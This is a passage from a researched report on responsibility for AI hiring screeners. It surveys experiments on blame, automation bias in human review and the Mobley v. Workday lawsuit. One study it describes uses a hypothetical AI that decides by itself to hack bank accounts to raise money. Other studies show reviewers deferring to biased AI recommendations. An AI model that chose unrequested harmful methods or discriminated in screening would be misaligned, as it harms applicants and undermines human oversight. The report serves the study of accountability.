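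The two studies are therefore compatible. Wording may slightly affect how some readers judge a particular incident but have little effect on what they think about AI in general. A recruiter who works with the screener every day is probably less influenced by the wording than an applicant who has never used one.

### Blaming a machine that seems to have a mind

A machine can also seem to have a mind without anyone saying that it believes something. In one experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 163 people read about an AI that either gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Some participants read about it simply as an AI, while others read a version with a human profile, such as that of Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*, and had a dog.

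The profile raised people's average rating of the AI's mind only from 2.3 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, so it didn't convince them that they were reading about a person. Even so, blame for the AI rose by about two-thirds of a point, also on a seven-point scale. Blame for the programmers, the company and the government didn't fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

In another experiment, 101 people read about a video service whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". This time, participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties. Those who read about Tony gave the AI a larger share, and the company a smaller one, than those who read about an unnamed AI. An earlier study of 180 people, who also divided 100%, did not vary the descriptions, but participants who saw more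 mind in the AI tended to give it more responsibility and the company less.

The method probably explains much of this. If an AI's share of the blame rises from 20% to 30%, the other shares must fall by 10 points in total, even if nobody thinks the company did less wrong. Separate scales let participants blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less. The result for Tony is also statistically weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company, and the usual two-sided tests would roughly double both. The company still received a larger share than Tony. Joo's study therefore provides reasonable evidence that a humanlike machine attracts more blame, but much weaker evidence that this makes its owner seem less at fault.

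In many American injury cases, though, juries do divide a fixed total of fault, assigning percentages that determine who pays. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each considered two of four cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice. At first, they could assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, or the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI.

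The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of moving it all to the company. This can cost the victim money. Under the simplest rule, a victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $90,000, and under the harshest rule recovers nothing.

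None of the four cases concerned hiring, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary how they described the AI. But their result complicates the advice to stop people from blaming machines. If people aren't allowed to blame the screener, they could instead blame the recruiter who used it, or B for sending a résumé the software couldn't read properly. To direct the blame to the employer, someone would still have to explain what the employer did.

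### Discrimination without a prejudiced mind

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of hiring discrimination against women. In most of them, participants read about a fictional technology company whose first round of screening rated women lower than men, so hardly any women reached the hiring committee. The screener was either a human personnel specialist or an algorithm. The table gives participants' average ratings from six of the studies, out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

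| Participants | What they rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 in the US | The screener's prejudice | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| 770 in the US | Their outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| 458 in the US | Their outrage at the company afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 (difference not significant) |
| 211 in the US | How badly the company had behaved | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| 155 technology workers in Norway | Their outrage at the discrimination, out of 7 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
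| 225 men in the US and Canada | Whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

People were less outraged by the algorithm, apparently because they thought it less prejudiced. In the study of 770 people, the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The researchers first tested 240 people and found no significant difference in outrage, then registered a plan to recruit more before doing so. Adding participants after that result would be a reason for caution if this were the only study, but five further studies found the same reduction in outrage, including for discrimination by race and age. Among the Norwegian workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between the algorithm and the human, so ignorance about AI doesn't seem to be the cause.

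The results for the company are less uniform. Before participants heard about any discrimination, they were already more outraged at a company that screened résumés with an algorithm (23.6) than at one that used a human screener (11.4). Learning of the discrimination increased their outrage less when an algorithm was to blame, but they ended up no less outraged at the company that used it.

Among the table's measures concerning the company, liability shows the largest gap. Bigman and colleagues told participants that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice, then asked whether the company was intentionally prejudiced. Lower ratings for the algorithm may be sensible, because a specialist who keeps marking women down is better evidence of a wish to exclude women than software that has learned from old records. The researchers don't call the reduced outrage irrational. The study included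 no women and didn't ask about disparate impact, a claim that wouldn't require B to prove intent.

One of the other two studies, with 783 participants, varied who had programmed the algorithm. When the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, participants were as outraged as they were at a human screener (5.8 out of 7 in both cases). When the programmers worked for a company run by women that paid men and women equally, outrage fell to 5.0. People seem to attribute motives to an algorithm based partly on what they know about its makers, although participants may just have disliked the first company.

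The remaining study comes closest to testing the vendor's sentence about A. It tested two descriptions of the same screening algorithm on 737 participants. One presented the algorithm as something like a human on a hiring committee, which forms opinions and "uses its beliefs to select people it likes". The other presented it as a tool that computes information and scores applications. Participants saw the algorithm with beliefs as more prejudiced, with an average rating of 59.8 compared with 46.4 for the tool. But their outrage was almost identical, at 51.8 for the algorithm with beliefs and 52.1 for the tool.

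Bigman and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled each other out. The human description made the algorithm seem more prejudiced, and people who thought it more prejudiced tended to be more outraged. But among people who thought it equally prejudiced, those who read the human description were less outraged. A plausible explanation for the second effect is that people are more trusting and forgiving of humanlike machines, as other research has found, but this experiment didn't manipulate trust or forgiveness.

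The study has two limits as evidence about who answers to B. The human description included tastes, feelings, opinions and beliefs, so the effect of "beliefs" alone is unknown. Participants also rated their outrage at the algorithm's actions, not how responsible the employer was. The study shows that saying a hiring algorithm has beliefs can change what people think of the algorithm, but it gives no sign that this lets the employer escape blame or makes people angrier on B's behalf.

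### Two ways for the employer to lose blame

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite result. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so a difference between laboratories probably doesn't explain the conflict. The details of the stories may matter more, since information about the programmers was enough to make an algorithm seem as prejudiced as a person. Surdel and colleagues presented their studies as a conference poster, whereas Bigman and colleagues published theirs in full with several replications. The finding that people see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans is therefore better supported, though not universal.

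Suppose an audit shows that the employer's screener marks women down. The employer could benefit whether or not people see a mind in the screener. If they do, they may call it sexist and give it some of the blame, which may leave less for the employer if the shares must add up to 100%. If they don't, they may conclude that nobody meant any harm, and then be less outraged and less willing to find that the employer discriminated on purpose.

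This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect accountability by banning mental verbs. Replacing "the screener believed men were stronger" with "the tool calculated lower scores for women" might stop some readers from blaming the screener, but it might also make the discrimination sound accidental. However, Joo asked who was to blame, while Bigman and colleagues mostly asked how outrageous the discrimination was and whether anyone intended it. These are different questions, and the same person could think that the screener had no motives and that the employer was careless.

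A sentence about the employer's conduct might avoid both problems: "We bought the screener without checking whether it treated men and women alike." This describes the employer's carelessness whether or not the software has a mind. The study of programmers suggests that people respond to information about the companies behind an algorithm, but none of these experiments tested a sentence like this.

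### Who was free to choose?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what the AI did, not the verbs that described it. In each version of their story, an AI system hacks into bank accounts. About 160 people in the UK and the US rated how much the AI and its user were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
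|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Blame moved to the AI once it chose the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. People still didn't treat the AI like a person. In a study with the roles reversed, an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack. Participants rated the human's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. They rated the AI's blame for making the request at about 25.

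These results suggest that people would blame B's employer more if it had told the screener to penalise career breaks than if it had asked for "the best engineers" and the screener had penalised career breaks unprompted. In the second case, the employer might still deserve a good deal of blame for giving such a vague instruction and not testing the results.

Carro and Lagnado also found that blame depends on who else is in the story. In another study they added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of safety tests or failed to run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In a further study they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, their blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants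 rated each party on a separate scale, so blame can move from one party to another even when the ratings don't have to add up to 100%.

A drawback of the long paraphrase of "The system believed A was better" is that each party it names may make the others look less responsible. An employer could exploit this by listing every supplier involved in the screener. B might be better served by a letter that names all the parties and identifies which of them will answer the complaint.

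In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank. The team had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against some applicants, but the descriptions left it unclear who had done what. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. They assigned the human between 7 and 14 points more when the other member was an AI.

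People blamed an AI partner less than a human one even when they imagined being the other partner themselves. In the first study, they took 48 points of responsibility for themselves if they had worked with an AI, compared with 41 if they had worked with a colleague. They still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, so they did not always blame themselves more than the AI. When participants judged someone else, called Jo, they gave Jo 64 points with an AI partner and 55 with a human one.

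Nyilasy and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, but participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened than those with a human one. Participants thought the AI had less autonomy, and this accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. They also thought the AI had less of a mind, but that did not help explain how they divided responsibility. The questions about mind covered telling right from wrong, understanding feelings, remembering and planning, so they didn't isolate belief. These analyses also rely on correlations among participants' answers, so they can't prove what caused what.

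The result fits Carro and Lagnado's. People blame the AI when a story says it chose to hack the accounts, but when the story doesn't say who made the crucial choice, they tend to assume the human had more freedom to make it. If so, "our screener decided for itself what makes a strong engineer" should shift more blame to the screener than "our screener believed A was stronger", because a screener could believe A was stronger after following the employer's criteria exactly.

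An experiment could test this with four versions of B's rejection. Each version would say either that the screener "believed" A was stronger or that it "scored" A higher, and that either the employer or the screener had chosen the criteria. Readers would rate the employer, the vendor, the recruiter and the screener on separate scales. None of the experiments above varies the verb and the freedom to choose separately, and none uses a sentence in which the software says "I believe".

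The slider used by Nyilasy and colleagues also left out the bank's managers and the company that built the AI. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the human nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when that person is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. In the hiring case, that person would be the recruiter. People might assume the recruiter was free to overrule the score of 76, without knowing how little time the recruiter had.

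## How human reviewers handle a machine's recommendation

The recruiter in the running case is free to invite B despite the score of 76. But if the recruiter would have invited B and rejected A had their scores been swapped, the ranking determined the outcome, even though everyone called it a recommendation.

Agreement alone can't show this. A recruiter who accepts 95% of recommendations may be copying the screener or may have reached the same conclusions independently. To find out, someone has to reverse the recommendation and leave the candidates unchanged:

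influence = share who choose A when the system recommends A − share who choose A when it recommends B

If 95% of reviewers choose candidate A when the system recommends A, and 90% still choose A when it recommends B, the system's influence is the difference, 5 percentage points. If reviewers always followed the system, its influence would be 100 points.

### Three candidates in four minutes

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) reversed the recommendations in this way in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The scenarios covered eight well-paid occupations, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

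In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White men and two of them men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers excluded any choice that included him. Every remaining choice therefore favoured one group, with two men from that group and one from the other.

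Participants first chose without any AI. In three further scenarios, they saw a green tick or a red cross for each candidate. These marks supposedly came from an AI model, but the researchers had set them. In the neutral version, one man from each group received a tick. In the severely biased version, both men from one group received ticks and neither man from the other did. The moderately biased version favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, a rate based on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often participants favoured the White candidates.

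| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | Participants, well-paid jobs | Participants, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | Evenly balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
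| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Reversing the severe bias changed participants' choices by 81 points for well-paid jobs and 71 points for poorly paid ones. With moderate bias, their choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's rates. With no AI or a neutral one, they showed no significant preference for either group. The source of the ticks and crosses held no beliefs about the candidates, so a recommendation can largely determine a choice even when whatever produced it doesn't believe it.

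About half the participants rated the advice as good, and about half called it moderately important to their decisions. A low opinion of the advice gave limited protection against its bias. Participants who rated it poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when it was severely biased against those candidates than when they had no AI advice. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points when severe bias matched a common stereotype, such as White men in well-paid jobs, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar bias more easily. These comparisons were exploratory, so the findings are tentative.

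Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to reduce the effect. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with words such as "competent" or "unskilled". When participants took it first, selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype rose by about 13%. However, none of the direct comparisons between groups of participants was statistically significant, so the evidence is too weak for an employer to rely on the test as a remedy. Neither participants' test scores nor their hiring experience helped to predict their choices.

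### From paid volunteers to recruiters

Participants read in the instructions that they would be "pretending to screen resumes", so their choices affected nobody's job and no manager would later complain about a bad hire. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, told the University of Washington that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain and that the simulation gave the team more control. Real consequences might make a recruiter more careful, but a recruiter may also have less time. Participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate, while a recruiter with four hours to screen 400 applications has 36 seconds for each.

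A more serious limit is that the four main candidates were equally good. Following the ticks was a reasonable way to break a tie, and it didn't give the imaginary employer a worse hire. The 90% figure therefore applies to close calls, which may include the choice between A and B. It doesn't show that reviewers would accept a clearly worse candidate because software recommended him. Inattention may also have affected the results, since participants picked the unqualified man in 15% of all the original scenarios, even though the AI never recommended him.

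Professionals may follow advice less often without being better at telling good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. In an early account of the project, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they "largely ignored AI advice", which is very different from 90% agreement. Ignoring the advice didn't protect applicants from discrimination, however. The Lab later reported (2025) that using the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

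The most encouraging evidence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which covers 58,765 real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could use the list and then search for more people, or skip it, as they did for 21,695 jobs (37%). The paper reports a woman's chance of being contacted relative to a man's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

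For jobs where recruiters used the list, contacting only the software's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71, but the people recruiters actually contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Where recruiters didn't use the list, the ratio was 0.81. So at Jobindex the recommendations didn't determine who heard about a job, and recruiters who used them came closer to equal treatment than either the software alone or recruiters working without it.

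The comparison has two weaknesses. Recruiters chose when to skip the list, often because of the type of job, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may partly reflect which jobs they skipped it for. The ratios also compare all the men and women in the database, not only those qualified for each job. But the recruiters' work differed from the Prolific task in ways that could explain the better result. Jobindex recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per job, could search beyond the list and didn't see candidates' names or photographs. Wilson and colleagues' participants had five résumés and four minutes, and couldn't search for other candidates.

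### An employee called ALEX-3

Unlike these studies, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers, in this case managers in human resources and finance, check less carefully when an employer describes software as a person. Of the 1,261 managers who answered an initial survey, 23% said that their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. The experiment covers the 813 who returned for the second session and passed an attention check.

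The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents but were given one of three accounts of who had drafted them. Some read that they had used an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. The rest read the same about Alex, a human employee.

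The main measure of accuracy, called F1, combines the share of errors that a manager found (recall) with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 17 errors, and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.41 and F1 is 0.52. If only six of the ten flags are correct, F1 falls to 0.44.

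Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes, so calling software an employee didn't generally make managers careless. Average F1 was 0.48 for the AI tool, and the estimates for ALEX-3 and the human Alex were within half a point of that.

The result was different for managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the chart. Compared with managers in such organisations who read about a tool, those who read about ALEX-3 differed in three ways:

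- F1 was about 7 points lower, down from 0.44, a fall of about 16%.
- They asked for another reviewer 22 points more often, up from 50%, a rise of about 44%.
- When dividing 100 points of accountability for the documents, they gave themselves about 9 fewer and the AI about 8 more.

Wiles and colleagues think the "AI employee" label matters only where the organisation has made it credible. A manager who has never worked with an "AI employee" may treat the phrase as a gimmick, but one whose company gives software job titles may review ALEX-3's draft as a subordinate's work and consider the subordinate responsible for its mistakes. The human label produced no comparable fall in accuracy, so delegation alone doesn't seem to explain the effect.

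This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. If 23% of the 813 managers came from such organisations, there were only about 60 for each label. The difference in accountability between the two kinds of organisation was significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. Organisations with AI on the chart also tended to be larger and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not produce the same pattern, but other differences may remain.

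The two versions also described the drafting differently. In the tool version, the manager had used the software to draft the documents, while in the employee version ALEX-3 had drafted them. Managers might reasonably take less responsibility for a draft they had no part in writing.

The experiment suggests that recruiters may check less carefully if their employer names the screener Robin, gives it a job title and puts it on the organization chart. Wiles and colleagues didn't test whether the sentence "I believe A is the stronger candidate" would have that effect without the job title. Unlike most of the studies of blame, though, theirs measured how well people did the work as well as whom they held responsible.

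### How the result changed in the retelling

Several summaries present a result for a minority of managers as a result for managers in general. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers and says that they identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was an employee. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the 18%. Neither mentions that there was no average effect or that the result was restricted to organisations with AI on the organisation chart. A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues from BCG's research institute omits the same facts. Several of the study's researchers work at BCG, a consulting firm.

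The 18% figure may refer to the share of errors found rather than to F1. In the March 2026 paper, that share fell by about 7 points from 37%, a relative drop of roughly 19%. The 18% figure may also come from a later analysis. Either way, leaving out the average result is far more misleading than the small difference between 18% and 19%.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the effects as general and adds that participants given an AI employee worried more about losing their jobs. In the March paper, the label had no significant effect on that worry, which was only correlated with how managers' own companies talked about AI.

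Other coverage was more careful. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, says the overall differences were not statistically significant. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, covering a July 2026 version of the paper, says the label barely changed most managers' behaviour and reports the 16% figure for the minority.

The researchers had set up a reward for managers who asked for another review after finding fewer than half the errors, and a penalty for those who asked after finding more. In organisations with AI on the organisation chart, managers who read about ALEX-3 checked less well but more often made the choice that matched their performance. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the extra requests for review to Fortune as "passing the buck". That may be too harsh, since many of these managers were right to want a second reviewer.

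### Who controls B's rejection?

Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997. *Formal authority* is the right to approve or refuse. *Real authority* is effective control over what happens, which tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A minister who signs whatever the civil servants draft has formal authority, but the civil servants have most of the real authority.

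The recruiter in the running case has formal authority over both applications. The recruiter also has some real authority over A's, having read it when they could have found a reason to say no, but very little over B's, which they only glanced at. The ranking controlled B's rejection if the recruiter would have read the application properly had it come first.

It doesn't follow that the screener should answer to B. The employer set the recruiter's workload and could take back control at any time by hiring a second recruiter.

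Recruiters may not notice that they have lost real authority. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI. One recruiter, whose AI agent approved 15% of candidates, said, "I can almost blindly move those 15%" to an interview. That recruiter still felt in control, as "the responsible one" who told the bot what to do. Another used AI to filter applicants and saw no need to double-check the ones it had removed.

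Such a recruiter may rightly feel responsible while mistakenly believing they are in control. Surati and colleagues also found AI drafting job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides long before any ranking. If software wrote the criteria for the engineering job, a recruiter could read every word of B's application and still judge it by standards that no person had thought much about. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the sample was small and included only people who used these tools.

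### What would make the review a decision

Giving reviewers more time may help, but it isn't enough. With 40 applications instead of 400, the recruiter would have six minutes for each. At Jobindex, the treatment of candidates became more equal as recruiters went from viewing CVs to opening them and then to contacting people, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to the extra scrutiny. But in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers had 20 minutes for a handful of documents, and those who read about an AI tool found only about 41% of the errors.

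Reviewers also need information that the system hasn't filtered. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that AI summaries of interviews go to the hiring manager and that people very rarely check the full transcripts. If a summary of B's application leaves out B's best project, even a careful reader of the summary won't learn about it. The recruiter should have the application itself, the employer's criteria and the results of any audit, including how much scores change when someone changes a name or reorders the résumés. The employer could also hide the scores of 82 and 76 until the recruiter has written down a first opinion, though none of the studies above tested this.

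The recruiter has to be able to use that information. Surati and colleagues worry that junior recruiters who rely on AI never learn to assess candidates themselves. A recruiter who has only judged applicants with an AI score on the screen may have little basis for disagreeing with the score.

Independent review also depends on the reviewer's power to refuse the recommendation. Jobindex recruiters could ignore the list, and they did so often enough to suggest that the option was real. Surati and colleagues interviewed some recruiters whose companies had told them to use AI more. Even a recruiter with permission to overrule the screener may not do it if inviting B takes a written justification and a manager's signature, while rejecting B takes one click. An employer that wants independent review should make the two choices equally easy.

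According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating people to oversee AI can become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If the screener makes one serious mistake in 200 applications, a recruiter who checks all 200 will usually feel that the effort was wasted. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, apparently because better AI led them to stop paying attention. The employer could include some applications with deliberately wrong scores, to give recruiters errors to find and to measure how much the screener influences them.

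Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work, and setting minimum standards for review. Naming an owner does not ensure that the person has real authority, however. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) argues that most organisations already have AI policies and named executives but lack evidence that the authority they assign in writing exists in practice. A record of how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations could supply some of that evidence. For each application, it would show the recommendation, the reviewer's choice and reason, and how long the reviewer had the application open.

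If the recruiter overruled the screener only twice in 400 applications, the screener may have been excellent or the recruiter may have stopped checking its recommendations. The employer could ask a second recruiter to judge 50 of the same applications without seeing the scores. If the second recruiter disagrees with the screener about one of them, overruling it twice in 400 looks reasonable. If the second recruiter disagrees about 15, the first was probably approving the ranking without much thought, and the employer should reopen the rejections, including B's.

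## How courts and statutes attribute automated hiring decisions

If the employer refuses to reopen B's rejection and B decides to sue, B's lawyer will have to choose a defendant. The employer is the obvious choice, since it advertised the job and turned B down. But the vendor wrote the prompt that produced the 76, and it may sell the same screener to hundreds of other employers. An American lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, is testing whether applicants can sue the software company instead.

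### A hundred rejections and one software company

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company on February 21, 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and every employer had rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Mobley couldn't see how the software had treated him, so he inferred from the number and timing of the rejections that it was screening him out because of his race, age or disability.

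The federal statutes Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday replied that it was neither. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), one gap was that he hadn't said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a combination.

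Lin ruled on the new version that July in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers have handed it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as deciding which applicants get an interview.

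Most software companies would not be agents under this test. Lin imagined an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in determining whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others instead of applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

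Lin found that the use of software made no difference, because nothing in the statutes or earlier cases distinguishes delegating a function to "an automated agent versus a live human one". In an earlier case, a court held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. Lin observed that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

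Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college but doesn't tell the employers who use it. The lawyers accepted that an employer could be accused of intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. The employers in this example don't know, so if the vendor can't be sued either, nobody answers for a deliberate act. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Lin closed it by allowing the vendor, which did know, to be sued.

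People may blame the recruiter for a hurried rejection, but under this reading of the law, the legal claim would be against the companies. The appeals court for the western states held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the federal statutes on job and age discrimination. Lin didn't extend that protection to Workday, which is not an individual with limited resources and, according to Mobley, is not tightly controlled by its customers.

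### More than 15,000 applicants and no verdict

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective, a group of people who choose to join someone else's claim. It covers applicants aged 40 and over to whom Workday allegedly denied an "employment recommendation" after September 24, 2020. Workday objected that nobody could belong to the group because the company "does not recommend" anyone.

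Lin rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and the company had told the plaintiffs that one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin set three conditions for having been denied a recommendation:

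- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

An applicant can be injured even if the employer didn't follow the result, because Lin described the injury as having to compete on unequal terms. Someone who wouldn't have been hired anyway could therefore join to seek a change in the practice, though perhaps not to claim damages. Lin left the parties to work out which ratings count as a recommendation. They would have trouble classifying the rating of B, who scored 76, passed the employer's threshold and came second.

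Workday warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin replied that allegations of widespread discrimination are no reason to leave people uninformed. In July 2025 she added to the group applicants whom a second product, HiredScore, had scored or screened, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

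Workday has tried repeatedly to narrow the case. On March 6, 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring age claims without proving intent. Bussing, an employment lawyer, calls Workday's arguments in that round "sketchy" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. That seems too dismissive of Workday's age argument, because two federal appeals courts have accepted it. An older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta could therefore lose a claim that may continue in San Francisco. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

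The March order also removed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer, because the complaint didn't explain how software could detect either condition. Hughes's lawyers then alleged that the tools could use proxies such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin let the revised claim proceed on June 22, 2026.

The same June ruling allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, quote Lin's description of the alleged participant as "an actor (Workday, through its algorithmic decision-making tools)". In this description, the company is the actor and the software is the means by which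 it acts. Lin added that Workday would be liable for its own conduct under the California statute, whether or not any of its customers were also liable.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability, arguing that cost and complexity made individual lawsuits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Its main arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), were that each customer switches on and configures the features, that there is "no evidence" that the AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also argued that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence,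 from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The last argument is sensible, because if employers without the AI turned down the same people just as often, something else may explain the rejections. But a handful of people's experiences can't show what happened to thousands of others, and the two sets of employers may have been filling different kinds of jobs. Better evidence exists, but the plaintiffs can't get it. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for bias, but in a ruling Law360 reported on June 1, 2026, a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the test data.

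Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In the early stages, Lin had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and the test for preliminary approval of a collective is only slightly stricter.

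### "Don't make hiring decisions"

After the June ruling, Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers "maintain full control" of their hiring. In the November filings, it called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge.

In the District Court's 2024 order, Lin described the allegations differently, writing that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and had an "allegedly crucial role" in choosing which applicants advance. She also quoted Workday's website, which said the product could reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "dispositioning" to mean recording the outcome of an application, often a rejection.

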